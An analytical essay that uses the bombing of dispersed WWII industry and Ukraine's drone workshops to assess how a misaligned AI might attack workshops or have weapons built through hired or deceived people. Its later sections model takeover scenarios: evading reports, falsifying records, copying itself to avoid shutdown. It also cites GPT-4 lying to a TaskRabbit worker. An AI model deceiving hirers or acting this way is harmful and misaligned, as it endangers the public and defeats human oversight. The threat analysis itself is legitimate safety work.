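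Germany also used force to do this. In October 1944 about 48 percent of the industry's workers were foreigners, prisoners of war or Jews, many of them forced labourers. The Fighter Staff threatened plant managers with the Dachau concentration camp. A free country would have to persuade workers to move or train new ones, which would probably take longer.

### Why attacks on oil and railways did more harm

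After dispersal, German firms sometimes made subassemblies several hundred miles apart and depended on trains to bring them together, whereas workers in a large plant can move a wing to the next building. Allied air forces attacked the railways heavily from September 1944. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 700,000 in late October and 214,000 in early March 1945.

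Aircraft components were among the first goods to stop moving. They travelled in small consignments that railway workers had to sort in marshalling yards, which were among the bombers' main targets. Coal shipments fell less at first. The dispersed plants were still able to make parts after the final assembly plants had stopped receiving them, so the Survey concluded that dispersal had defeated its own purpose.

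Germany could not disperse its oil industry in the same way. Almost all its aviation fuel came from 13 huge synthetic plants, whose output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The same plants supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, and some of the gas for making synthetic rubber. Fuel shortages cut pilot training and, by January 1945, had almost ended production of every aircraft type except jets.

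The largest oil plant, Leuna, shows how much repeated attacks mattered. Several thousand workers had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and they kept repairing it after later ones. But the Allies bombed it 22 times in all, and its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. If they had stopped for four months, as they did at Schweinfurt, Leuna might have recovered.

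Some of the difference between aircraft plants and oil plants came from the size of the attacking force, which was smaller in the earlier raids. In the second half of 1944, the Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany, compared with 150,700 tons in all of 1943, and German fighters were no longer a serious threat.

Gilbert, a professor of business economics, doubted that strategic bombing of transport had achieved much. He pointed out that crews could quickly repair damaged yards, and that Germany sent more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-hit ones before its Ardennes offensive in December 1944, although civilian freight had to give way. His account and the Survey's are partly compatible, because a railway can still carry priority army trains after it has stopped reliably delivering small boxes of parts.

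Germany mostly could not switch electricity between regions, but the Allies thought it could, so they largely ignored the power grid. The Survey calculated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity, and secret German minutes show that officials feared the Allies would discover this.

### Did dispersal defeat the bombers?

The Survey's summary puts German aircraft output at 15,596 in 1942, before any attack on the plants, and at 39,807 in 1944. (The Survey's 1947 report gives 15,556 for 1942.) Much of the increase had causes other than dispersal.

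The industry had idle capacity, and ambitious programmes from August and October 1943 had already led firms to order more materials. Raids in late 1943 hit mainly final assembly, so unfinished parts piled up, and workers turned them into aircraft the following spring. Germany also switched to smaller planes, and fighters rose from 18 percent of the weight of airframes produced in December 1942 to 72 percent two years later. According to *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021), later research has also discredited the claim, which the Survey helped to spread, that armaments minister Albert Speer worked an economic miracle.

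The Survey could not establish what happened to all the aircraft recorded for 1944. German generals reported having only 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings in June. The missing aircraft may have been lost on the way to their bases, destroyed on the ground, or left without fuel or pilots. The summary report also left open the possibility that German officials had inflated the figures. According to a blog post, *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), the Survey found a gap of 17,000 aircraft and suspected that officials had "rigged" the accounts, but the post does not identify which Survey volume it relies on. The Survey's aircraft specialists accepted 39,807 as the number delivered.

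Those specialists also compared output with German plans to estimate how many aircraft the bombing had prevented. They put the loss at about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000, or about three-quarters of what it had planned. They attributed about half of the loss to direct damage to airframe plants and the rest to dispersal. If the plans were too optimistic, the true loss was smaller. Frydag thought industry could have met them without the bombing, but his committee had helped to draw them up.

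One reading of these figures is that the forced dispersal was itself the damage. The specialists wrote that the bombing would have been worthwhile even if it had only forced the industry to disperse. The other reading is that dispersal defeated the raids on factories, because direct attacks on plants could then barely reduce Germany's capacity. The specialists agreed with this too, and thought that an industry that stayed in its large plants would probably have lost as many aircraft or more.

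Both readings can be right because they make different comparisons. With its factories dispersed, Germany built thousands fewer aircraft than it would have if it had never been bombed, but probably more than if it had kept its large plants and endured the raids. The estimate is also consistent with no gain from dispersal. The benefit was mostly temporary. Fighter output rose from March to September 1944, and then the railway attacks cut the links between the workshops. By the end of the war, Germany was trying to bring production together again underground and in two giant concrete bunkers, both about half built.

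### Japan's hasty dispersal

Long-range American bombers began attacking Japan from the Mariana Islands in late November 1944, aiming mainly at aircraft-engine plants. By 9 March 1945 they had dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs, and less than 10 percent of the bombs had hit the target areas. American air forces dropped about 62,000 tons on the German aircraft industry over the whole war. The Japanese nevertheless decided that they would eventually lose their main engine plants and hurriedly moved production out of them.

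Japan's dispersal of aircraft production went badly, according to the Survey's Pacific summary (also in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys*, 1987). The constant demand for aircraft had prevented any earlier move, so the tunnels, buildings, roads, railway spurs and power connections were not ready. Engine output had already been falling since mid-1944 because the special steels needed for engines were running short, and it fell steeply during the dispersal.

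The steel shortage makes it hard to tell how much of the fall came from the move. But Japan lacked much of what had helped Germany. German firms had idle machines and could stockpile parts before they moved, and the Air Ministry had drawn up a plan two years earlier.

### Ukraine's drone workshops

Most of Ukraine's drone industry grew up scattered during the war, so it largely avoided having to move existing factories. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research centre OSW, counts 41 newly registered aerospace firms in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. The category includes makers of crewed aircraft, but OSW attributes nearly all the growth to drones.

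The counts do not measure the number of workshops. A registered firm may have several sites or none in operation, and many people assembled drones at home with money that volunteers had raised. OSW found that the home workshops gave Russia fewer large factories to destroy and could adapt drones to what a particular military unit wanted.

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and OSW expected it to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) estimates that it made about four million "robotic and autonomous systems" in 2025 and was on track for five to six million in 2026. That category may include land and sea vehicles, so the figures may not be exactly comparable.

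Horowitz and colleagues judge that Russia has not meaningfully reduced Ukraine's drone production, despite sustained strikes on factories and supply routes. They point out that Ukraine has no equivalent of a specialised shipyard or a large American arms plant for Russia to destroy. Ukraine's growing output supports their judgment, but they do not estimate how many more drones it would have made without the strikes. German output also rose in 1944, even as bombing deprived Germany of thousands of aircraft.

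A shortage of money may have limited Ukraine's output more than missiles have. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that the country has $25 billion to $40 billion of unused defence production capacity, which they attribute to a lack of capital. The European Union was finalising a €90 billion loan in mid-2026, including €6 billion for drones.

Having many small producers caused some of the same problems in Ukraine as in Germany. Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models, which differ in assembly methods, operating procedures and quality standards. Between 60 and 80 percent of strikes by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, fail to destroy the target. Russian jamming and armour cause many of those failures, so the figure is a poor measure of workmanship.

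In December 2024 the government began requiring drones to be certified as meeting technical standards. This slowed purchasing and, according to OSW, created opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry opened a digital platform through which brigades in key sectors can order directly from approved manufacturers. By October it had approved only a dozen or so firms, far fewer than had entered the industry.

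### How much of a Ukrainian drone comes from China

Estimates of Ukraine's dependence on China range from 9.5 to 98 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

| Chinese share | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98% | Imported complete drones weighing up to 7 kg, in 2024 |
| About 32% | Imported complete drones weighing 7 to 25 kg, in 2024 |
| 9.5% | Imported complete drones weighing over 25 kg, in 2024 |
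| About 90% | Optical fibre for drones available on the market, in 2025 |
| About 38% | Reliance on Chinese components, in 2025 (measure not defined) |

The 98 percent figure covers nearly 600,000 small drones that Ukraine bought ready-made. It does not cover the parts inside the 2.2 million drones that Ukrainians built that year.

The 90 percent applies only to glass fibre. Some drones trail a thin strand of it that carries the pilot's commands and the video, which makes them immune to jamming. A Ukrainian factory can build the rest of the drone and still be unable to finish it without Chinese fibre.

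The 38 percent comes from Horowitz and colleagues, who write that nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war and that the share has since fallen. Taken literally, this would mean most Ukrainian drones now contain no Chinese components. That is hard to reconcile with OSW, which lists Chinese motors, lithium-ion batteries, carbon fibre, cameras, antennas and circuits among the industry's supplies. The figure may instead be an average share of parts, by number or by value, which could be accurate even if every drone still needed something from China.

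The average share of Ukrainian parts in a drone is a poor guide to what would happen if China stopped selling, because a mostly Ukrainian drone still cannot fly without its motors. Hundreds of workshops that buy the same motors would all stop together. OSW thinks a cut-off is unlikely. Most Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries, especially Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. A ban on sales to Ukraine alone would therefore have little effect, and OSW doubts that China would stop exporting to everyone. But China's licensing rules for rare earth magnets show that it will restrict sales to many countries at once when it has a reason.

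### When dispersal works

The three countries differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate a single cause, but a few conditions seem to matter.

For dispersed production to work, the product has to be simple enough to make in a small workshop. People can assemble a small drone at home from bought parts, whereas a wartime fighter needed large jigs and a precisely machined engine. Ukraine's success with drones does not extend to power stations, and Russian strikes on the grid have caused long blackouts.

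Dispersal also requires movable tools. German jigs bolted together and were not fixed permanently to the floor, so crews could take them to a new site. Airframe makers also used few heavy machines. Forges and oil plants were much harder to move. The Survey's investigators thought the bombers would have done better against workshops further up the supply chain, such as forges that made crankshafts and the few foundries that cast complicated parts for jet engines.

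Dispersed workshops need a way to get supplies after an attack. Germany's dispersed factories were all vulnerable because they depended on the railways. Parts for small drones fit in a van, and vans can change route more easily than trains, but the workshops still need fuel, roads and electricity.

Air defence matters because it limits how often an attacker can return. The Survey concluded that camouflage, dispersal and underground factories all helped somewhat, but none was really effective once Germany had lost control of the air. Ukraine has kept Russian aircraft from flying freely over its cities, so although Russia can still send missiles and drones, it can't bomb a plant week after week as the Allies bombed Leuna.

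Finally, Ukraine gets motors from Chinese factories and money for drones from European governments, and Russia attacks neither. Germany, by contrast, lost its Romanian oil supply when Soviet troops occupied Romania in August 1944. A worldwide attack might hit every supplier, so the Ukrainian case probably overstates how well the same workshops would do in one.

### How an AI attacker could differ from a bomber force

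No war has yet tested dispersed workshops against an AI attacker, but we can ask which of the bombers' problems an AI would also have.

The Allies often did not know where the small plants were. Their intelligence got worse after the German aircraft industry dispersed, and they estimated that it built 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the number recorded. A modern workshop leaves far more traces than a wartime shed in a Bavarian forest. It orders parts online, receives deliveries, uses electricity, and employs people who carry phones. An AI that broke into a motor supplier's sales records could get a list of addresses without searching any photographs. A platform like the one Ukrainian brigades use to order drones could reveal who makes what.

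This would not make every site easy to find. Russia has satellites, spies and hackers, and it has still not stopped Ukraine's production. But an AI could search many kinds of records at once and keep updating its list of sites as workshops moved.

Small sites were also poor targets for large bombers. Across the war, only about 20 percent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A small attack drone can cost less than $10,000, and at that price an attacker could send ten at each of 300 workshops for at most $30 million, less than many individual factories cost. A misaligned AI would still need people or machines to build and launch the drones, which may be harder than finding the targets.

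An AI might also choose better targets than the Allies did. They attacked final assembly first, did not begin their main attack on oil until mid-1944, and mostly left the power grid alone. German officials discussed the grid's weakness in meetings, but the Allies did not have the minutes. An AI inside a planning ministry's computers could read such discussions as they happened.

Software attacks, such as tampering with a shared design file, could reach many sites without bombs. German plants kept parts interchangeable by exchanging physical master jigs, and bombers could not make 300 factories produce wings that did not fit.

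A software attack usually leaves tools and stocks intact, so workers with clean copies of their designs and machines they can run by hand could restart much sooner than the crews at Leuna could rebuild pipes and furnaces. The AI could attack again only if it kept its access. A defender could make workshops harder to find and sabotage by keeping supplier lists off shared networks, varying delivery routes and storing enough parts on site to last through a long interruption. But if the locations were secret, police and inspectors could also lose track of workshops capable of making weapons.

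## How people acting for an AI could have weapons made

The secrecy that protects a country's drone makers from attack could also protect people making weapons for a misaligned AI. Until robots can replace workers, such an AI would need people to act for it, and might look for them among honest firms, strangers doing odd jobs, or sympathisers.

### The steps from a goal to a weapon

The AI would need a design, money, materials and components, and people or firms to make the weapon. It would also have to avoid suspicion until it used the weapon. If a firm refuses the work, the AI can ask another, but if someone tells the police, the whole plan may fail.

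There is no public record of an AI having a weapon made for its own purposes. Parts of the process have happened separately, either with a person directing the AI or with no AI involved.

| Step | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People have used chatbots to research attacks | An AI deciding by itself to design a weapon |
| Money | AI agents have paid for goods with their owners' permission | An AI holding large sums that nobody else controls |
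| Makers | AI agents have ordered goods and offered people paid errands | An AI recruiting people to make weapons |
| Materials and components | Armed groups have bought them on ordinary markets | An AI buying them for a weapon of its own |
| Secrecy | Armed groups have run hidden workshops | An AI hiding one from both the police and the company that runs the AI |

For simple weapons, the AI would not have to design anything. Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that people had downloaded one American group's gun files more than 100,000 times before the State Department got the group to take them down. Making a complicated weapon takes more than drawings, because somebody also has to work out why the first copies fail.

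AI agents rarely control much money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had asked for money online, but a person still controlled the chatbot's wallet. Visa and Mastercard both announced services in 2025 that let AI agents make purchases for a cardholder. An AI that wanted more money could steal it, as North Korea's hackers regularly do, and for an AI that is good at hacking, getting money may be the easiest step in having weapons made.

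### What AI agents have paid people to do

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude looked for suppliers, set prices and emailed people at a partner firm, Andon Labs, who restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked Claude into discounts. Claude also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of what an AI could manage now.

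On the marketplace RentAHuman, both people and AI agents can hire someone to run physical errands. Pereira (2026), in *RentAHuman.ai*, presents this as a reversal of the usual worry about automation, because the machine is the employer. An AI agent can connect to the site directly, post a task and set a budget. People near the task's location then apply, and the site holds the payment in escrow. Example tasks include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and documenting an event.

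RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work, from over 100 countries, but gives no figure for jobs that an AI has commissioned and paid for. A Wired reporter who signed up in early 2026 mostly found tasks that promoted AI start-ups. The site is better evidence that people will accept an AI as a customer than that AIs are hiring many people.

There is also some evidence that a model will deceive the person it hires. In a 2023 safety test, evaluators gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal that required solving a puzzle a website used to block robots, and the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated TaskRabbit on the model's behalf.

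In each of these cases a person or a company had set the AI to work, given it an account and kept the ability to stop it. The errands were also short and needed no special skill. Making a weapon usually takes weeks of work by people who can use tools, which gives them more time to wonder what it is for.

### Suppliers who do not know what they are making

Firms have filled ordinary-looking orders for parts that went into secret weapons programmes. In the late 1980s Iraq hired the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull to build a gun with a barrel about 150 metres long. Two British steel companies, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, made sections of the barrel, which the paperwork described as pipes for the petrochemical industry. British customs officers seized the last sections at a port in April 1990.

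Walter Somers had been suspicious. Hal Miller, a member of parliament, later said he had passed the company's concerns to the government in 1988, but the work continued. A supplier's questions help only if officials follow them up.

A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges for the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, which was supplying Libya's secret nuclear programme. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying the parts. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised work at the factory, later said he had been passing information to the CIA.

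These cases show that an AI would not need local workshops to get weapon parts made, since contract manufacturers were making them decades ago. But both customers had experts who knew exactly what to order and could judge what arrived. Both also had to ship the parts across borders, where officials eventually caught them.

Deceived people have also carried out attacks. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said the men who hired them had told them it was a prank for a video show. Prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both in 2019. The men had met the women in person and rehearsed the prank with them, so the deception was more elaborate than an online job advert.

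Recruiters can also hire people for violence without meeting them. In March 2024 arsonists set fire to an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. A young British man had taken the job from Russia's Wagner group over Telegram and found others to light the fire. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. An AI could plausibly do what Wagner's recruiter did, since the work was sending messages and promising money. However, the police soon caught the group, and arson takes little skill. Online recruiters would have a harder time finding competent machinists willing to break the law for a stranger.

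### Collaborators who know

An AI might instead find people who share its aims or are devoted to it. They would tolerate risks that a hired worker would not. But AIs have the least experience recruiting such people, and anyone an AI approached and failed to persuade could report it.

In the closest case so far, a man carrying a crossbow broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He had already made his plan when he described it to the chatbot, which encouraged him.

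Devotion to a cause does not give people the skill to make weapons, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo found in the 1990s. Aum had plenty of money and thousands of members, including trained scientists. It bought machine tools and planned to make about a thousand assault rifles, but had completed only a prototype when the police raided its buildings in March 1995. It also built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. Small quantities of sarin that Aum made still killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground.

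Aum's record is reassuring about large-scale production and worrying about small-scale production. An AI might avoid some of Aum's failures, which came from having too few people with the right expertise, because it could advise many workers at once on their problems. How much such advice can replace years of practice at a machine is one of the main uncertainties in this argument. Even an excellent engineer will give poor advice to a worker who describes a fault badly or doesn't notice it.

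### What workshops have made for armed groups

Arms-control researchers call making weapons outside industrial factories "craft production." It includes work by village gunsmiths, people with 3D printers, gangs with computer-controlled machine tools, and people who convert blank-firing weapons to fire live ammunition.

*Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024) surveyed United Nations member states for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Of the 80 that replied, 58 said that people made or used such weapons in their country. Simple weapons were the most common. Handguns appeared in 44 replies, shotguns in 38, rifles in 29, sub-machine guns and machine guns in 15, and grenade launchers or mortars in 5.

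These are counts of countries, so they do not show how many weapons people made. Small Arms Survey's *Beyond State Control* reports that the total is hard to estimate, partly because most such weapons are difficult to trace. It found that these weapons make up most of the guns used in crime in some places and that their quality varies widely. Some gunsmiths depend on the trade for their living.

Printed guns are a small but growing part of this. In November 2025 Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Security Council that they were becoming easier to get on illegal markets, according to Africanews' *Global concern over one billion illegal firearms circulate worldwide* (2025). The headline exaggerates, because the world's roughly one billion firearms include many legal ones.

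UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) reports a significant increase in printed guns since 2020 but describes them as a marginal part of the illegal trade. Most of the people involved are criminals. UNIDIR counts at least 52 documented incidents worldwide in which extremists engaged with printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025, about one every two months.

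Buyers can get good-quality weapons made in workshops. In Ecuador, investigators working with Interpol took eight months to uncover a group that made about five close copies of a commercial rifle a week. The group bought components from abroad, had 3D printers and computer-controlled machines, and sold the rifles in several countries for far less than the originals cost. Criminals in Brazil have also made high-quality copies of factory weapons. Vecchioni also points to skilled gunsmiths in Ghana, who make working automatic and semi-automatic guns by older methods.

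Other home-made guns have been poor. In October 2019 a far-right attacker in Halle, Germany, used several guns he had made, which jammed repeatedly. He could not get into the synagogue he had planned to attack, but he killed two people nearby. In 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a home-made gun in Japan, where other guns are very hard to get. One weapon that works once is enough for an assassination, but an AI trying to defeat a police force or an army would need thousands that work reliably.

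### Myanmar's printed guns and other wartime workshops

The best-documented use of printed guns in a war comes from Myanmar, where rebels have been fighting the army since it seized power in 2021. *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar* (Primitivi, 2024) describes a gun that rebels could make in about two weeks for less than $500, not counting the printer. At that pace, a person working alone would finish about 26 in a year. Rebels could make the guns in small workshops or in bases near the fighting.

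Rebels have used printed guns in only a few combat operations. They train new fighters with them, which frees better weapons for the front, or carry them on hit-and-run raids to capture factory-made guns, which they prefer. Printing therefore helped unarmed people start fighting, and many of their later weapons were captured from the army.

Skilled people helped as well. Radio Free Asia's *Defector group says 4 combat weapons in production* (2022) reports on a workshop run by soldiers who had left Myanmar's army. Some had graduated from the army's academy and others had worked in its artillery directorate. They tested eight weapons and chose four to produce, including an automatic sub-machine gun. Analysts disagreed over how much difference the weapons would make.

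An armed group that controls territory can do much more. Islamic State ran weapons workshops in and around the Iraqi city of Mosul until the army retook the city in 2017. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, visited some of the workshops in late 2016 and found that they were making standardised mortar rounds in large numbers, with written quality checks. The workshops bought much of their material in bulk, mostly from Turkey. Islamic State had a city's machinery and workforce and did not have to hide from the local police, so its output is a poor guide to what secret workshops could make.

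Improvised drones have followed a similar pattern. Islamic State fitted explosives to commercial drones, and in October 2016 one killed two Kurdish fighters who had picked it up to examine it. Rebels in Myanmar print drone frames and small bombs to drop from them. Yemen's Houthi movement described its long-range drones as home-made, but UN investigators found many foreign components in them.

In nearly all these cases the workshop made the easy parts and bought the difficult ones. Some designers of printed guns are trying to end that dependence, and UNIDIR describes a strong shift towards designs that need no regulated components. This shift weakens controls on gun parts, but a gun still needs ammunition, which Vecchioni's survey did not cover. Drone motors, batteries and electronics are also used in ordinary consumer products, so governments can't restrict them as tightly as gun parts.

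### The argument over printing nuclear weapons

Arms-control specialists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether 3D printing weakens efforts to stop the spread of weapons. Volpe and Kroenig brought the debate to prominence with *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015). They compared building a nuclear weapon to solving a jigsaw puzzle and thought getting the pieces was one of the hardest parts, because attempts to buy or make centrifuge components tend to alert foreign governments. They argued that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of these components at home, quickly and with little skill, so inspectors would have fewer purchases to notice and no unusual factory to look for.

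Nelson, a nuclear security researcher, replied within six weeks. She accepted that printing was changing how weapons spread but thought it was affecting conventional weapons first. She saw two bottlenecks for nuclear weapons. Exporting countries already restricted the special steel used in centrifuges, both as powder and in solid pieces, so having a printer did not make it easier to buy. Printed parts also needed expert finishing, and it was difficult to give printed steel the properties of conventional steel.

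Kelley, a fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion. He pointed out that a weapon needs materials such as plutonium and high explosives, which are not readily available in any form. He thought that in most cases printing would give no advantage to a group, or even a state, secretly trying to build a weapon. Marco Fey of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt wrote on the PRIF Blog in 2017 that nobody was claiming a printer could make a complete nuclear weapon or even an entire centrifuge, but he still wanted governments, companies and universities to treat the subject with more urgency.

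The two sides disagree mainly about which step is hardest. Printing makes a bomb easier to build if the main difficulty is shaping the parts, but changes little if it is the materials and knowing how to finish, assemble and test the parts. Volpe later allowed that printing might change little, noting that countries have long been able to make basic centrifuge parts in simple machine shops. Earlier advances in automatic machine tools also had little visible effect on relations between countries with nuclear programmes.

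In that later work Volpe moved from how easily a country can build weapons to how well others can tell what it is building. Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons draw on the same technology, so a country that enriches uranium only for electricity can still frighten its neighbours, who may then arm themselves or attack. A new technology is most dangerous when it makes both weapons easier to build and civil programmes harder to distinguish from military ones.

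Volpe thinks printing could make it harder or easier to tell whether a site is making weapons. Inspectors can tell what a factory makes from its moulds, while a printer may hold a file for a medical implant one day and a weapon part the next. But printers also record what they do, and their manufacturers often collect the data. These records, if unaltered, could help an honest country show inspectors that it prints only civil parts.

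The same reasoning applies to a town workshop. An inspector who finds a stamping die for a weapon part has strong evidence of weapon-making, but a general-purpose printer is no evidence of it. The owner's records could show what the printer had made, but an AI that had taken over the workshop's computers could falsify them.

### RAND's view of 2040

For *Additive Manufacturing in 2040*, Johnston, Smith and Irwin (2018) interviewed 11 people from the industry and ran a workshop for 25 experts at RAND, an American research organisation. The report opens with a scenario in which a radical group prints a swarm of armed drones in 2039. They used the scenario to show what worried them, and did not consider it likely.

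Johnston and colleagues were mainly concerned that police and intelligence services, which learn about violent groups by following purchases and shipments, would have fewer of both to follow if those groups printed their own weapons. The first sign of a new weapon could then be an attack. The researchers also expected sanctions to become less effective, because a country cut off from world trade could print spare parts for its aircraft and weapons.

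The experts disagreed about almost everything else. Their estimates of the share of goods that printers would make in 20 years ranged from 5 to 90 percent. One thought that people could print very complex parts with no expertise. Another said that someone still had to assemble them, and that "you can't hit print and get a combustion engine". Evidence from the workshops in Myanmar and Ecuador supports the second expert.

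Johnston and colleagues doubted that governments could stop a determined and well-funded group. They thought background checks on printer buyers would fail once printers could make most of their own parts. They considered limiting access to rare or dangerous raw materials the most promising form of prevention, since it would at least keep the most destructive weapons out of reach. Nelson took a similar position and also recommended controls on metal-powder printers. In September 2024, the United States began to restrict exports of some advanced metal printers.

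RAND's *Four Ways 3D Printing May Threaten Security* (2018) concluded that printed guns were unlikely to be a major new threat, because they were unreliable and professionally made guns were cheap and easy to buy. Printed guns have improved since then, but professionally made guns are still cheap and easy to buy in the United States. That is not true in Japan, or for anyone who cannot safely approach a dealer. Craig Schwartz, a Californian police captain, worried less about the number of printed guns than about who would choose to make them.

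### How much local workshops would add

An AI could already order a machined part from a contract manufacturer, and some websites quote a price within minutes of receiving a design file.

Suppose an AI asks one firm after another to make a suspicious part. Each firm accepts with probability *a* and makes a report that stops the project with probability *r*. Otherwise it declines and forgets about it. If the AI can approach *n* firms, the chance that one accepts before any of them reports it is

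*a* / (*a* + *r*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *r*)ⁿ)

Suppose 5 percent of firms would accept the AI's request and 1 percent would report it. With ten firms to ask, the AI succeeds 38 percent of the time. With either a hundred or a thousand, it succeeds 83 percent of the time, because by the hundredth firm it has almost certainly found one that accepts or one that reports it. The United States alone has thousands of machine shops, so adding more would hardly change the AI's chances of getting an ordinary part.

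Adding firms would make a difference where few exist. Only a few companies can forge very large steel parts or make the most advanced chips, so an AI that needed either would soon run out of firms to ask. Spreading a rare capability from ten firms to a hundred would more than double the AI's chances in the example. So the danger depends less on the number of workshops than on whether they can do something few others can.

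The rate at which firms report suspicious orders matters more than the number of ordinary firms, so a thousand careless workshops would be more dangerous than ten thousand careful ones. At a reporting rate of 1 percent, an AI that needs six parts, each from a separate search, has about a 33 percent chance of getting all six. If checks on orders raised the rate to 3 percent, the chance would fall to 6 percent. If new workshops were less watchful and the rate fell to 0.5 percent, the chance would rise to 56 percent. These percentages are invented, and real firms differ in how suspicious they are.

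It is hard to say whether small local workshops would be more careless than large contractors. A large contractor may have staff who check customers against sanctions lists, and a two-person shop does not. But a worker in a small shop often sees the whole product, while a worker in a large factory may see only a tray of identical brackets. Small shops also tend to know their customers, so an order from a stranger would stand out more.

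Local production would most clearly reduce outside scrutiny by keeping goods away from borders. Iraq's gun barrel and Libya's centrifuge parts both had to cross the sea, whereas a part driven ten miles within the country doesn't go through customs or need an export licence.

### Output, informants and survival

Small workshops each produce little, so a large arsenal needs many of them. The workshop in Ecuador made about 260 rifles a year. To produce 10,000 in a year, an AI would need 39 like it, and if each had five workers, 195 people would know something about the work. If each person had a 2 percent chance of going to the police during the year, the chance that nobody did would be about 2 percent. With one hidden plant that needed only 20 people, it would be 67 percent.

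But an informant in one workshop may know nothing about the other 38, and losing one would cut output by less than 3 percent. If police closed two at the end of every month and nobody replaced them, the remaining workshops would still make about 70 percent of the planned rifles by the end of the year. A single plant that the police found after three months would have made 25 percent. Dispersal protects an illegal producer from the police for the same reason that it protects a legal one from bombers, and it fails for the same reasons. If all 39 workshops depended on one supplier of barrels, the police could stop production by finding that supplier.

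If an AI were the only link between the workshops, the company running it could stop the scheme by switching it off, unless the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or its collaborators knew enough to carry on without it.

Low output matters less for drones than for rifles. The earlier example of an attack on 300 workshops used 3,000 small drones, and Ukraine's makers produced about that many every seven hours in 2025. A secret network would be far less productive because, unlike Ukraine's makers, it would have to hide from the police. Even at one-thousandth of Ukraine's rate, it would finish 3,000 drones in about nine months. It would also need explosives, which governments control more strictly than motors.

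An AI might not need secret workshops if it could influence a legitimate buyer. A defence ministry that relied on an AI to plan its purchases could order weapons from its usual suppliers, and workers would have no reason to report the order. The AI would still have to gain control of the weapons after delivery. This scenario is as speculative as a network of hidden workshops, and distributing production would do little to make it easier or harder.

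Local workshops would probably matter most after a crippling attack had begun. In normal times they compete with contract manufacturers worldwide, but if ports and freight networks stopped working, they would be the only places still able to make things. Defenders would want them to make pumps and generators, and an AI's collaborators might want to use the same machines to make weapons. Neither side could make much without motors, chips and metal from elsewhere. The AI would have to stockpile these before trade stopped, and large purchases by buyers with no obvious use for them might be the clearest warning of an attack.

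## Whether scattered workshops could build a robot workforce

A misaligned AI could use robots it controlled to run workshops without human workers, who might ask questions, quit or call the police. With enough robots, it could also replace the people whose ordinary jobs keep AI running.

### What AI still needs people for

People generate AI's electricity, repair its cooling equipment and make its chips, so they can stop it. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

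To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power stations, cables and buildings. Growing would be harder, because they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build more power stations. No major industry runs without people yet. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that farms have far more machinery than in the year 1000, but output would still fall to nothing if nobody operated it.

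In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, debated how soon this could change. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce them or find enough who were willing. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the jobs that machines can't do are spread across the world, such as those at a mine in Chile that needs somebody on site. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent.

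An AI could be dangerous before then. Cotra thinks it might take control of the world while still relying on people for some physical work, as long as it could keep them working.

### The three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought tries to estimate how quickly machines could take over physical work once AI can do most thinking. It presents the work as a rough note. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

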